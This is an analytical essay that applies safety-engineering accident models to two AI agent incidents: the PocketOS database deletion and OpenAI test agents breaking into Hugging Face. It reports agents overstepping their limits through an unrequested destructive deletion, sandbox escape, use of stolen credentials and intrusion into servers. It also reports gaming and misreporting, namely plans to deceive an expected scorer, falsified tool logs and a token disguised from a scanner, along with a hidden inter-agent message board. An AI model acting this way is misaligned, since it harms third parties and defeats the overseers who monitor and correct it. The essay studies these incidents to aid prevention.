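# Systems-safety accident models applied to AI agent incidents

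## What an accident model is and where an AI agent fits in one

An accident model is a general explanation of how accidents happen. Safety engineers use these models to investigate accidents and to find dangers in a design before anyone builds it. Most of the well-known models were developed for factories, nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. They can also apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and sending requests to other computers. In 2026, such agents deleted a company's data and broke into another firm's systems. The usual headline about such an event is that the model "went rogue", which attributes the accident entirely to one component. Investigators in other industries have long had similar explanations, such as pilot error or a stuck valve, and have often found them too incomplete to prevent the next accident.

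### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools, which are functions that ordinary software can run, for example to search files, execute a command or send a request. A program called the scaffold surrounds the model and gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Many engineers call this program a "harness". Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses that word for the software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

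The scaffold runs a loop. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. OpenAI's Codex runs much the same loop, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop as common to all AI agents.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example. A programmer asks the agent to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which ones fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. An automatic style checker finds a problem, so the agent corrects the style, runs the tests once more and saves the new version. At each step the model produces text that names the next tool and what to do with it. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model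 reads next.

An agent can use the same loop to read a file or erase a database. Which commands succeed depends on the permissions in the scaffold and the credentials the agent can reach. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems use to recognise an authorised user, and a database normally accepts a valid key whoever presents it. The operator is the person or company that puts the agent to work and decides what it may access. The model's developer, the scaffold's author, the operator and whoever issued the key therefore all contribute to any one action, though sometimes one firm fills all of these roles.

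### Loss, hazard, incident and near miss

Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as an unacceptable loss of something stakeholders value, such as life, property, a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control it. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and how near the city is, which engineers can't control.

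A hazard also has to be a state that the designers never want. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Likewise, an agent often needs to write to a database to do its job, but being able to write to data unrelated to its task is a hazard.

Terms for the events themselves are less settled, according to OSHwiki, an online reference of the EU's workplace safety agency. Wood and Allford's *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (2025) uses "incident" as the umbrella term. It defines an accident as a release of energy or hazardous material with significant consequences. A near miss is a release that did no serious harm but might have done so in other circumstances, and a potential accident is an unsafe act or condition that was stopped before any release. By these definitions, an agent that permanently destroys customer records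 has caused an accident. If a recent backup restores the records within minutes, the deletion is a near miss. If the database refuses the delete command, the event is a potential accident. NEBOSH's *Introduction to Incident Investigation* defines a near miss more broadly, as an event that causes no harm but could have. The broader definition is more useful for agents, because whether a command is refused or is carried out and then reversed may depend only on which credentials the agent happened to find.

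Wood and Allford do not count deliberate releases, such as sabotage, as accidents, but they do count them as incidents that people can learn from. People still disagree about whether an agent's break-in is deliberate in that sense, but it can be called an "incident" either way.

### One accident read in three ways

Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that accident models impose patterns on accidents. They influence which data an investigator collects and which factors the investigator counts as causes.

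A hospital keeps its vaccines in a cold room that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. On a Friday evening, an electrician repairing a corridor light switches off a circuit marked "spare" on the panel. The circuit powers the cold room's compressor and, since a renovation two years earlier, the standby compressor too. When the room reaches 8 °C, the alarm unit sends one text message to a pharmacist and nothing more until someone acknowledges it. The hospital had ordered that setting after staff complained about repeated messages. The pharmacist is on holiday with her work phone off, and by Monday the vaccines are ruined.

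In a chain-of-events model, the accident runs from the switch to the compressors, the rising temperature, the unread message and the spoiled vaccines. Each event causes the next, and prevention means removing an event or breaking a link, for example by relabeling the panel or retraining the electrician. An investigator can trace the chain back to the electrician's hand, or further to the wrong label, the renovation, or the budget that left no money for new drawings. Leveson argues that the choice of an initiating event is arbitrary, because one can always add an earlier one. Which event gets called the "root cause" therefore depends on the investigator's rule for when to stop.

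An investigator who thinks in barriers asks what stood between the power cut and the ruined stock. The barriers were a label, a standby compressor, an alarm, and perhaps a weekend check that nobody made, and each had a gap. Looking at barriers reveals that the two compressors shared a circuit, so a single switch disabled both, a fact the chain tends to hide. The remedies follow from these gaps (a separate circuit, a second person on the alarm list), and the inquiry ends once it has explained the gap in every barrier.

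The third reading treats the accident as inadequate control. The investigator asks who was supposed to keep the room cold, what each of them believed, and what information reached them. The facilities manager controlled electrical work and trusted a panel drawing that the renovation had made inaccurate. The pharmacist controlled the stock and took silence to mean that the room was cold. The alarm setting had cut off the feedback that would have corrected her or a colleague, and nobody in the hospital had the duty of checking that electrical work left the cold room powered. The electrician, who did what the label implied, has little part in this explanation. The remedy is to change who must tell whom and to add a regular "all is well" signal whose absence raises the alarm. This inquiry goes deeper and takes more work, and it has no natural end either, since one could follow the line of control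 up to the ministry that funds the hospital.

All three readings rest on the same facts, and none is false. Real investigations also allow more than one explanation. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot asked for the approach to a radio beacon named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon. Nobody disputes the request or the entry, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including the crew's failure to cross-check the entry, the computer's design, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence. She writes that choosing only one may reveal more about the person choosing than about the accident.

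### From dominoes to control loops

The oldest accident model still in use is that of H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance man whose work on industrial accidents dates from 1931. He was writing about factories, where employers could blame injuries on bad luck. He pictured an injury as the last in a row of falling dominoes, which could be prevented by removing an earlier domino, usually the worker's unsafe act. He also proposed a fixed ratio of minor to major accidents. Wood and Allford call this ratio "not credible", but they keep the underlying idea that the causes of small accidents can also produce large ones.

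The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing in 1984 with the Three Mile Island reactor accident in mind, wanted to explain disasters caused by several small failures that combine in a way no operator could have understood in time. The psychologist James Reason, in books published in 1990 and 1997, objected to inquiries that ended with the last person to touch the controls. He drew attention to weaknesses that managers and designers had introduced years earlier. He pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and this became the best-known image in the field.

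In 1997 Jens Rasmussen argued that an organisation under pressure to cut costs moves step by step towards the edge of safe operation, until some ordinary variation sets off an accident. Leveson applies this to the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984. The plant had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced its workforce, so in her view, if a worker had not left out a safety disk, something else would have started the leak. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker complained that the mechanical vocabulary of existing models described this slow drift poorly.

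Leveson presented her own model, STAMP, in the 2004 paper and then at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She developed it to explain accidents in which every part works. Erik Hollnagel set out his functional resonance method in a 2012 book. Unlike models that look only for failures, it accounts for the small adjustments people constantly make to get work done, which occasionally combine to cause an accident.

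The schools disagree on how to tell this history. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* places all of these authors, including Heinrich, in one long tradition of systems thinking. Leveson and Thomas argue instead that the domino and Swiss cheese models are "essentially equivalent" versions of a chain of failures, and that only STAMP goes beyond it. This reading is partisan, since Leveson devised STAMP, and it is hard on Reason, who wanted investigators to look past the last event in the chain. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) also says that Hollnagel's description of traditional safety work bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

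### Why software strained the older models

Leveson describes an accident at a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the program leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. Catalyst happened to have just entered the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. Because the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air, although no component, including the software, had failed.

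Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show what the chain model leaves out. In the usual reconstruction, the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors, and the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The chain model defines events as faults, or deviations from intended behaviour, so it excludes behaviour that the designers intended. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander. Duplicating the software doesn't help much either, since two copies with the same wrong requirement will do the same wrong thing.

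In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, where developers assumed something untrue about the system or did not foresee one of its states. She expects AI in process control to worsen the existing difficulties between operators and automation, but gives no data to support this forecast.

The same problem arises with AI agents. If an agent deletes records with a valid key, every component may pass its tests afterwards. Agents also add a new difficulty, because nobody writes a rule for each of their actions, whereas the reactor's programmers worked from a written rule that an investigator could compare with the program's behaviour. The operator gives the agent a task in ordinary prose, and training has shaped its responses in ways that no one specified line by line. There may therefore be no definite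 answer to whether the agent "did what it was specified to do". This makes it hard to distinguish a component failure from a bad requirement, and much of Leveson's criticism rests on that distinction.

An investigator can place the agent differently depending on the accident model. In a chain-of-events model, the agent's command is one link, and the investigator may be tempted to stop the analysis there. In a barrier analysis, the agent is usually the source of danger that permissions, approvals and backups should have protected against. In a control analysis, the agent has two roles. It is a controller that acts on files and databases based on whatever the text in its context indicates about their state. It is also something the operator is supposed to control, using whatever feedback the scaffold provides.

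### Explaining, predicting and assigning responsibility

A model that explains an accident well may be useless for forecasting the next one. Chain models have an apparent advantage in forecasting because they combine estimates of how often each part fails into a probability for the whole sequence. This calculation requires failures to follow a stable statistical pattern, and Leveson and Thomas point out that neither software nor people meet that condition. The method can fail even for hardware. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The other models can have a more modest aim. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) concedes that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but holds that a thorough analysis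 of its hazards can prevent whole classes of accident.

Assigning responsibility for an accident is separate from explaining it, and interferes with the explanation. Leveson observes that when the aim is blame, the backward search for causes tends to stop at the first person or thing that is suitable to blame. In most of the reports she examined on aerospace accidents involving software, investigators stopped there, usually at the operators, without asking why the operators had acted as they did. Wood and Allford want to separate inquiries meant to find lessons from those meant to establish fault, because people who fear punishment hide what happened. When an accident involves an AI agent, the search can stop at the agent, which may suit every company involved because no court can fine an agent.

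The analysis most useful for preventing accidents can be the least useful to a court. In the vaccine case, the control analysis spreads the explanation across the facilities office, the pharmacy, the renovation and the alarm order. A hospital board could act on that immediately, but a judge deciding who should pay for the vaccines would need another standard.

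## Two agent incidents of 2026, step by step

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing left one another unauthorised messages, and in July about 700 agents took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

The two incidents are useful for comparing accident models because they have so little in common. At PocketOS, one agent took a single action that did all the damage within seconds. At OpenAI, many agents acted over several weeks, and staff noticed signs of trouble more than once. A model that explains one incident well may explain the other poorly. Both incidents also left an unusual amount of documentation, although most of it comes from companies with a reputation to protect.

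### PocketOS, 24 to 27 April

PocketOS makes software that rental firms, mostly car-rental operators, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data at Railway, which rents out servers and storage. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool that supplied the scaffold, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The date comes from the AI Incident Database's entry *Cursor*. The sequence of events comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the day after the incident.

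The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a credential for Railway's servers, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent then sent Railway one request to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live database customers relied on, and the backups disappeared with it. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

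Within ten minutes Crane had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane also asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and that it had checked neither the volume nor Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As quoted, the rule concerns commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent's answer extended it to storage. (Whether such an answer is evidence of what produced the action is a separate matter.)

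On Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe still had their records and kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

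Cooper restored the data from Railway's disaster backups within an hour on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* also reports that the restoration took an hour. It began about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway then changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. When sungkhum asked about Railway's plans in the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone answering as "we" confirmed the two-day delay.

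The event was more than a near miss even if every record was recovered, because the rental firms lost a Saturday's normal business and did emergency work by hand.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic all had a part in the event, but of these four only PocketOS and Railway have given an account of it. Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" against actions that could destroy a live system, but this describes the product in general and doesn't give Cursor's account of what happened on 24 April.

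Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request, which he reproduces, and about the token, which the agent found on the user's machine. They disagree about what Railway had offered its customers before the incident.

Crane writes that Railway gave him no way to limit a token, so every token gave access to everything. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, which cover a whole account, a workspace, or a single project, and says customers can limit a project token to one environment. Crane's was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane seems to be wrong that a token can't be limited to one environment, but right that it can't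 be limited to certain operations. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description would let a customer create a token that can change web addresses but can't delete storage.

Both men agree that deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects by hand, already held deletions for 48 hours. He calls the route the agent used "legacy" and writes that the agent bypassed protections Railway had built. But Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a deletion on or around 13 April, a Railway employee tells another customer that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. The employee quotes a warning to that effect from the API's documentation. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab also describes code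 with both an immediate and a delayed path. The word "legacy" rather obscures the fact that the behaviour was documented and deliberate.

It is harder to establish what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume as the original data, and he quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own. He doesn't say where the ordinary backups were, so he doesn't answer Crane's main complaint. It is also unclear why Railway's employee told the customer in the April thread that the loss was permanent if Railway kept offsite copies for everyone.

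Published accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane's post of 27 April confirms the recovery but does not say that it was complete, and Tom's Hardware concluded "apparently in full". The Deep Dive describes the restoration but also reports that a three-month gap remains, between PocketOS's last external backup and the deletion. The copy Crane restored on Saturday had that gap, so the article is probably repeating a fact that was out of date. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Thirty hours is how long Crane had been waiting for an answer when he wrote his post, and by then his customers were already working again with old data.

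PocketOS most likely got back all or nearly all of its data after about two days. This account relies on statements from PocketOS and Railway, which by then had reconciled and were promising to improve Railway's tools together.

Crane's account also contradicts itself on a smaller point. He quotes Cooper's public reply and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

### OpenAI, May and June: notes in the package store

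OpenAI described the other incident in a technical report. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), gave a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were not paid, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for those.

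OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from the internet and the rest of its network. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package store for them, using JFrog's product Artifactory. Many agents shared the same credentials for the store. OpenAI later found that an agent had written a file to it as early as 20 April.

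On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not intended it to be. The agent tried to reach the documents through the package store and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it could not open, so it left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. The credentials OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

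By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly with the help of information in the notes. At about the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not record what the team decided to do. On 26 May, agents in separate research used access tokens accidentally exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others, and created a repository on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in, but it was an early case of its agents writing to an outside company's platform without permission.

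### The alert, the outage and the restart

By late June, agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do without the filters that normally stop them from doing such work, so it switched the filters off.

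On 26 June, agents in one ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

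The run went on for another week. Agents used their administrator rights to run their own code in the store and exchanged commands and credentials through the notes. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity brought the store down, and on 5 July another alert led responders to investigate. This time they found an administrator account that no employee had created, and they took the store offline.

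Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI put a rebuilt store into service, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the routes that the agents had used, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild erased the old messages. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this time about the message board or what it meant for agents to communicate this way. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days before the store came down for repairs. On 7 July OpenAI approved the restart of its cyber tests.

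### The new message board and the break-in, 8 to 13 July

Wijk and colleagues write that, in the restart, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets that let them run for days. The first agents in their data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, an agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Later that day agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. OpenAI dates the start of the new board to 16:01 UTC, when an agent first wrote to the part of the store that became the board. Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00, when an agent posted the first message there meant for others. The message asked for ideas. That agent's task was built around a flaw that could not yield the flag, because the target program discards the flaw's output. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188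 messages. Some of the agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed.

Impossible tasks were common. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, have never received a correct answer from any model. This share may be lower because an agent can sometimes obtain a flag through another flaw. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

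Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving anything. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents were mistaken. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of that work on.

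The agents became interested in Hugging Face through this effort because they expected to find material about the test on its site. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers to return confidential data. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in, and at 16:07 UTC one of them ran its own commands on a production server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

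Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took production credentials and some private data. They also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage company and broke into software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The outside researchers suspect that an unrelated process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining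 agents on 13 July.

### Detection, containment and disclosure

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package store. Nothing yet connected the activity to Hugging Face. While staff investigated, agents were moving through OpenAI's own research systems, and by 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a third model, which had played no part in the earlier attack. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the store. At 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

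On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside OpenAI, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

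### Where OpenAI and the outside researchers differ

The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The outside researchers based this conclusion on about 1,300 agent transcripts, but they used other AI agents to read most of them and warn that those readers made mistakes. OpenAI's description may fit the early requests for test material better than it fits the attack.

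The sources also differ on the credentials of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 in the dataset where the agent found them, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The difference matters little to what followed.

A more serious disagreement concerns the records. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave the researchers. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

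## What "the model went rogue" claims, and what could show it

An investigator who concludes that "the model went rogue" is using an accident model with one component. The phrase runs four claims together, so that evidence for one easily passes for evidence for all of them:

- The decisive cause of the loss lay in the model.
- The model departed from what people had told it to do.
- It did so knowingly.
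- Nothing else needs explaining.

Everything the phrase claims about the model can be true while the last claim is false.

### Explaining the attempt and explaining the success

In the Hugging Face break-in, the full case against the model would be that the agents' own choices were decisive, that their instructions ruled those choices out, and that the agents recognised this. Even if all three claims were true, they would explain why the agents tried to break in but not why they succeeded. Someone would still have to ask how the agents reached the internet through a package store that OpenAI had rebuilt two days earlier, why on-call staff had let a similar run continue in June, and why OpenAI took eleven days to notice. Similarly, when a bank clerk knowingly steals from a customer's account, the bank must still explain how one clerk could move the money alone.

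The agent's behaviour at PocketOS, however bad, can't explain why a token created for managing web addresses could also delete storage, or why Railway's server carried out the request at once.

"Rogue" also suggests an exception, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. Behaviour that common is normal for that model in that setting. OpenAI instead describes the setting as unusual, calling it an "outlier scenario" in which models faced impossible tasks, persisted for a long time, and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

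The phrase is accurate in one respect, because nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. That separates the event from a criminal's misuse of a model. An explanation that left out the agents' choices would be missing a cause.

### The opposite slogan

Engineers often answer that guardrails were missing and that the model is rarely at fault. Railway made this argument in the title of its post about PocketOS, promising that guardrails would fix an AI that "wants to nuke your database". The argument is strong for PocketOS because Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes if the 48-hour delay that Railway later added had been in place on 24 April.

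It also has some support at OpenAI. The company had deliberately run the agents without the protections of its commercial products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, running the model with a commercial product's scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every task) could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a second model review actions from the incident, and reports that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

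But a system prompt is text that the model reads. If it works as a guardrail, fewer agents attempt the break-in, but it doesn't close any network route or revoke any credential. A hundredfold drop is therefore evidence about how the model behaves under different instructions, and someone who thinks the fault lay in the model could cite it too.

The word "rarely" is also a claim about frequency, and the available evidence suggests otherwise, at least for difficult work. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions". METR had collected 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from published reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests, so they can't give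 a rate for ordinary use, but they make it hard to treat the model's conduct as a negligible part of the explanation.

Like the rogue slogan, the guardrail slogan reduces an incident to one cause. It takes the model's behaviour as given, which leaves unexplained why an agent with a credential problem went looking for someone else's key. It also assumes that a guardrail will keep working as its designers intended. When a security scanner rejected one agent's upload because the file contained a database token, the agent reasoned that it should disguise the token.

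In its technical report, OpenAI drew one set of lessons for security and another for alignment, rather than accepting either slogan. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. CyberScoop summarised OpenAI's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. That wording is the journalist's, but it fits the report's structure.

### What the PocketOS agent's "confession" is worth

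Crane's title said that the agent had "confessed in writing", referring to its answer to a question he asked after the deletion. The scaffold would have sent the model his question along with the text of the session so far, and the model wrote a reply that fitted both. The reply can accurately report anything in that text, but it isn't a recording of what led to the deletion.

Parts of the agent's account are easy to check. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of its tool calls would confirm or refute that. It also quoted a rule from its instructions, and Crane could compare the quotation with the original. The log would not show whether the agent had guessed, as it claimed, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Only reasoning that the model wrote before it sent the request could support that claim.

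Sycophancy is another reason for caution. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that users may reward answers for being agreeable rather than correct, and that training on such feedback can make a model sycophantic. A sycophantic model would accept full blame when writing to a man who had just lost his database, whether or not that was accurate.

If every word of the confession is true, though, the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume and did not know that the volume held customer records. That counts against the charge that it knowingly destroyed the live data. The confession does support the claim that the agent took a destructive step nobody had asked for, without checking what it would destroy. Whether the agent broke a written rule is uncertain, because the rule as quoted concerned git commands. It is much clearer that the agent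 departed from its task, and the request that reached Railway's server proves this even without the confession.

### Logs and reasoning recorded at the time

The server's record of that request is good evidence because the agent wasn't involved in keeping it. An independent log can show what an agent did, when, and with which credential, but not whether the agent recognised a limit before crossing it.

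Early reporting on the Hugging Face break-in had this problem. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face had the traces that the agents left on its servers, but in such traces an intruder that thinks it has permission can look much like a careful one that knows it has none.

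The agents' reasoning traces, which OpenAI held, showed something different. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces one that describes an attack on a third party with a leaked token and adds, "This is arguably unauthorized." This is better evidence than an answer given to an accuser afterwards, because the model wrote it during the attack, when no one had accused it of anything.

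Reasoning traces still have weaknesses as evidence. Ezell and his co-authors cite Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind a model's output, and Baker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. A trace that doesn't mention a limit is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it. A trace that states the limit is stronger evidence that the model did recognise it, because it shows at least that the limit was in the text from which the model produced its next action.

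An incident investigator can use "knowingly" in a narrow sense, meaning that the agent's own text stated a limit and the agent then crossed it, without settling whether a language model can know anything in the human sense. It helps to find cases in which the same kind of statement changed what an agent did, and there are a few on the message board. One agent identified the work on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and held back on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had hijacked and asked the board for consent. A fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the email was dropped. Reasoning about limits could evidently affect these agents' actions, though in most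 cases it didn't.

### How the outside researchers worked

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, and the conditions they worked under determine how much can be concluded from it. They had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days, and the later visits changed their findings considerably.

On the first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. This set covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a plain text search for the message board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. To test whether the new collection was complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents look for the author of each.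 The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. The collection of about 1,300 transcripts thus appears to cover nearly all the agents involved and a little over 90 per cent of what they did on the board.

The transcripts were too long for the three researchers to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and then read selected passages themselves. Sol's analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and they admit that they often had to defer to it. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents seem more honest or more capable than they were. Sol was also one of the two models that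 carried out the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt that they would have caught any.

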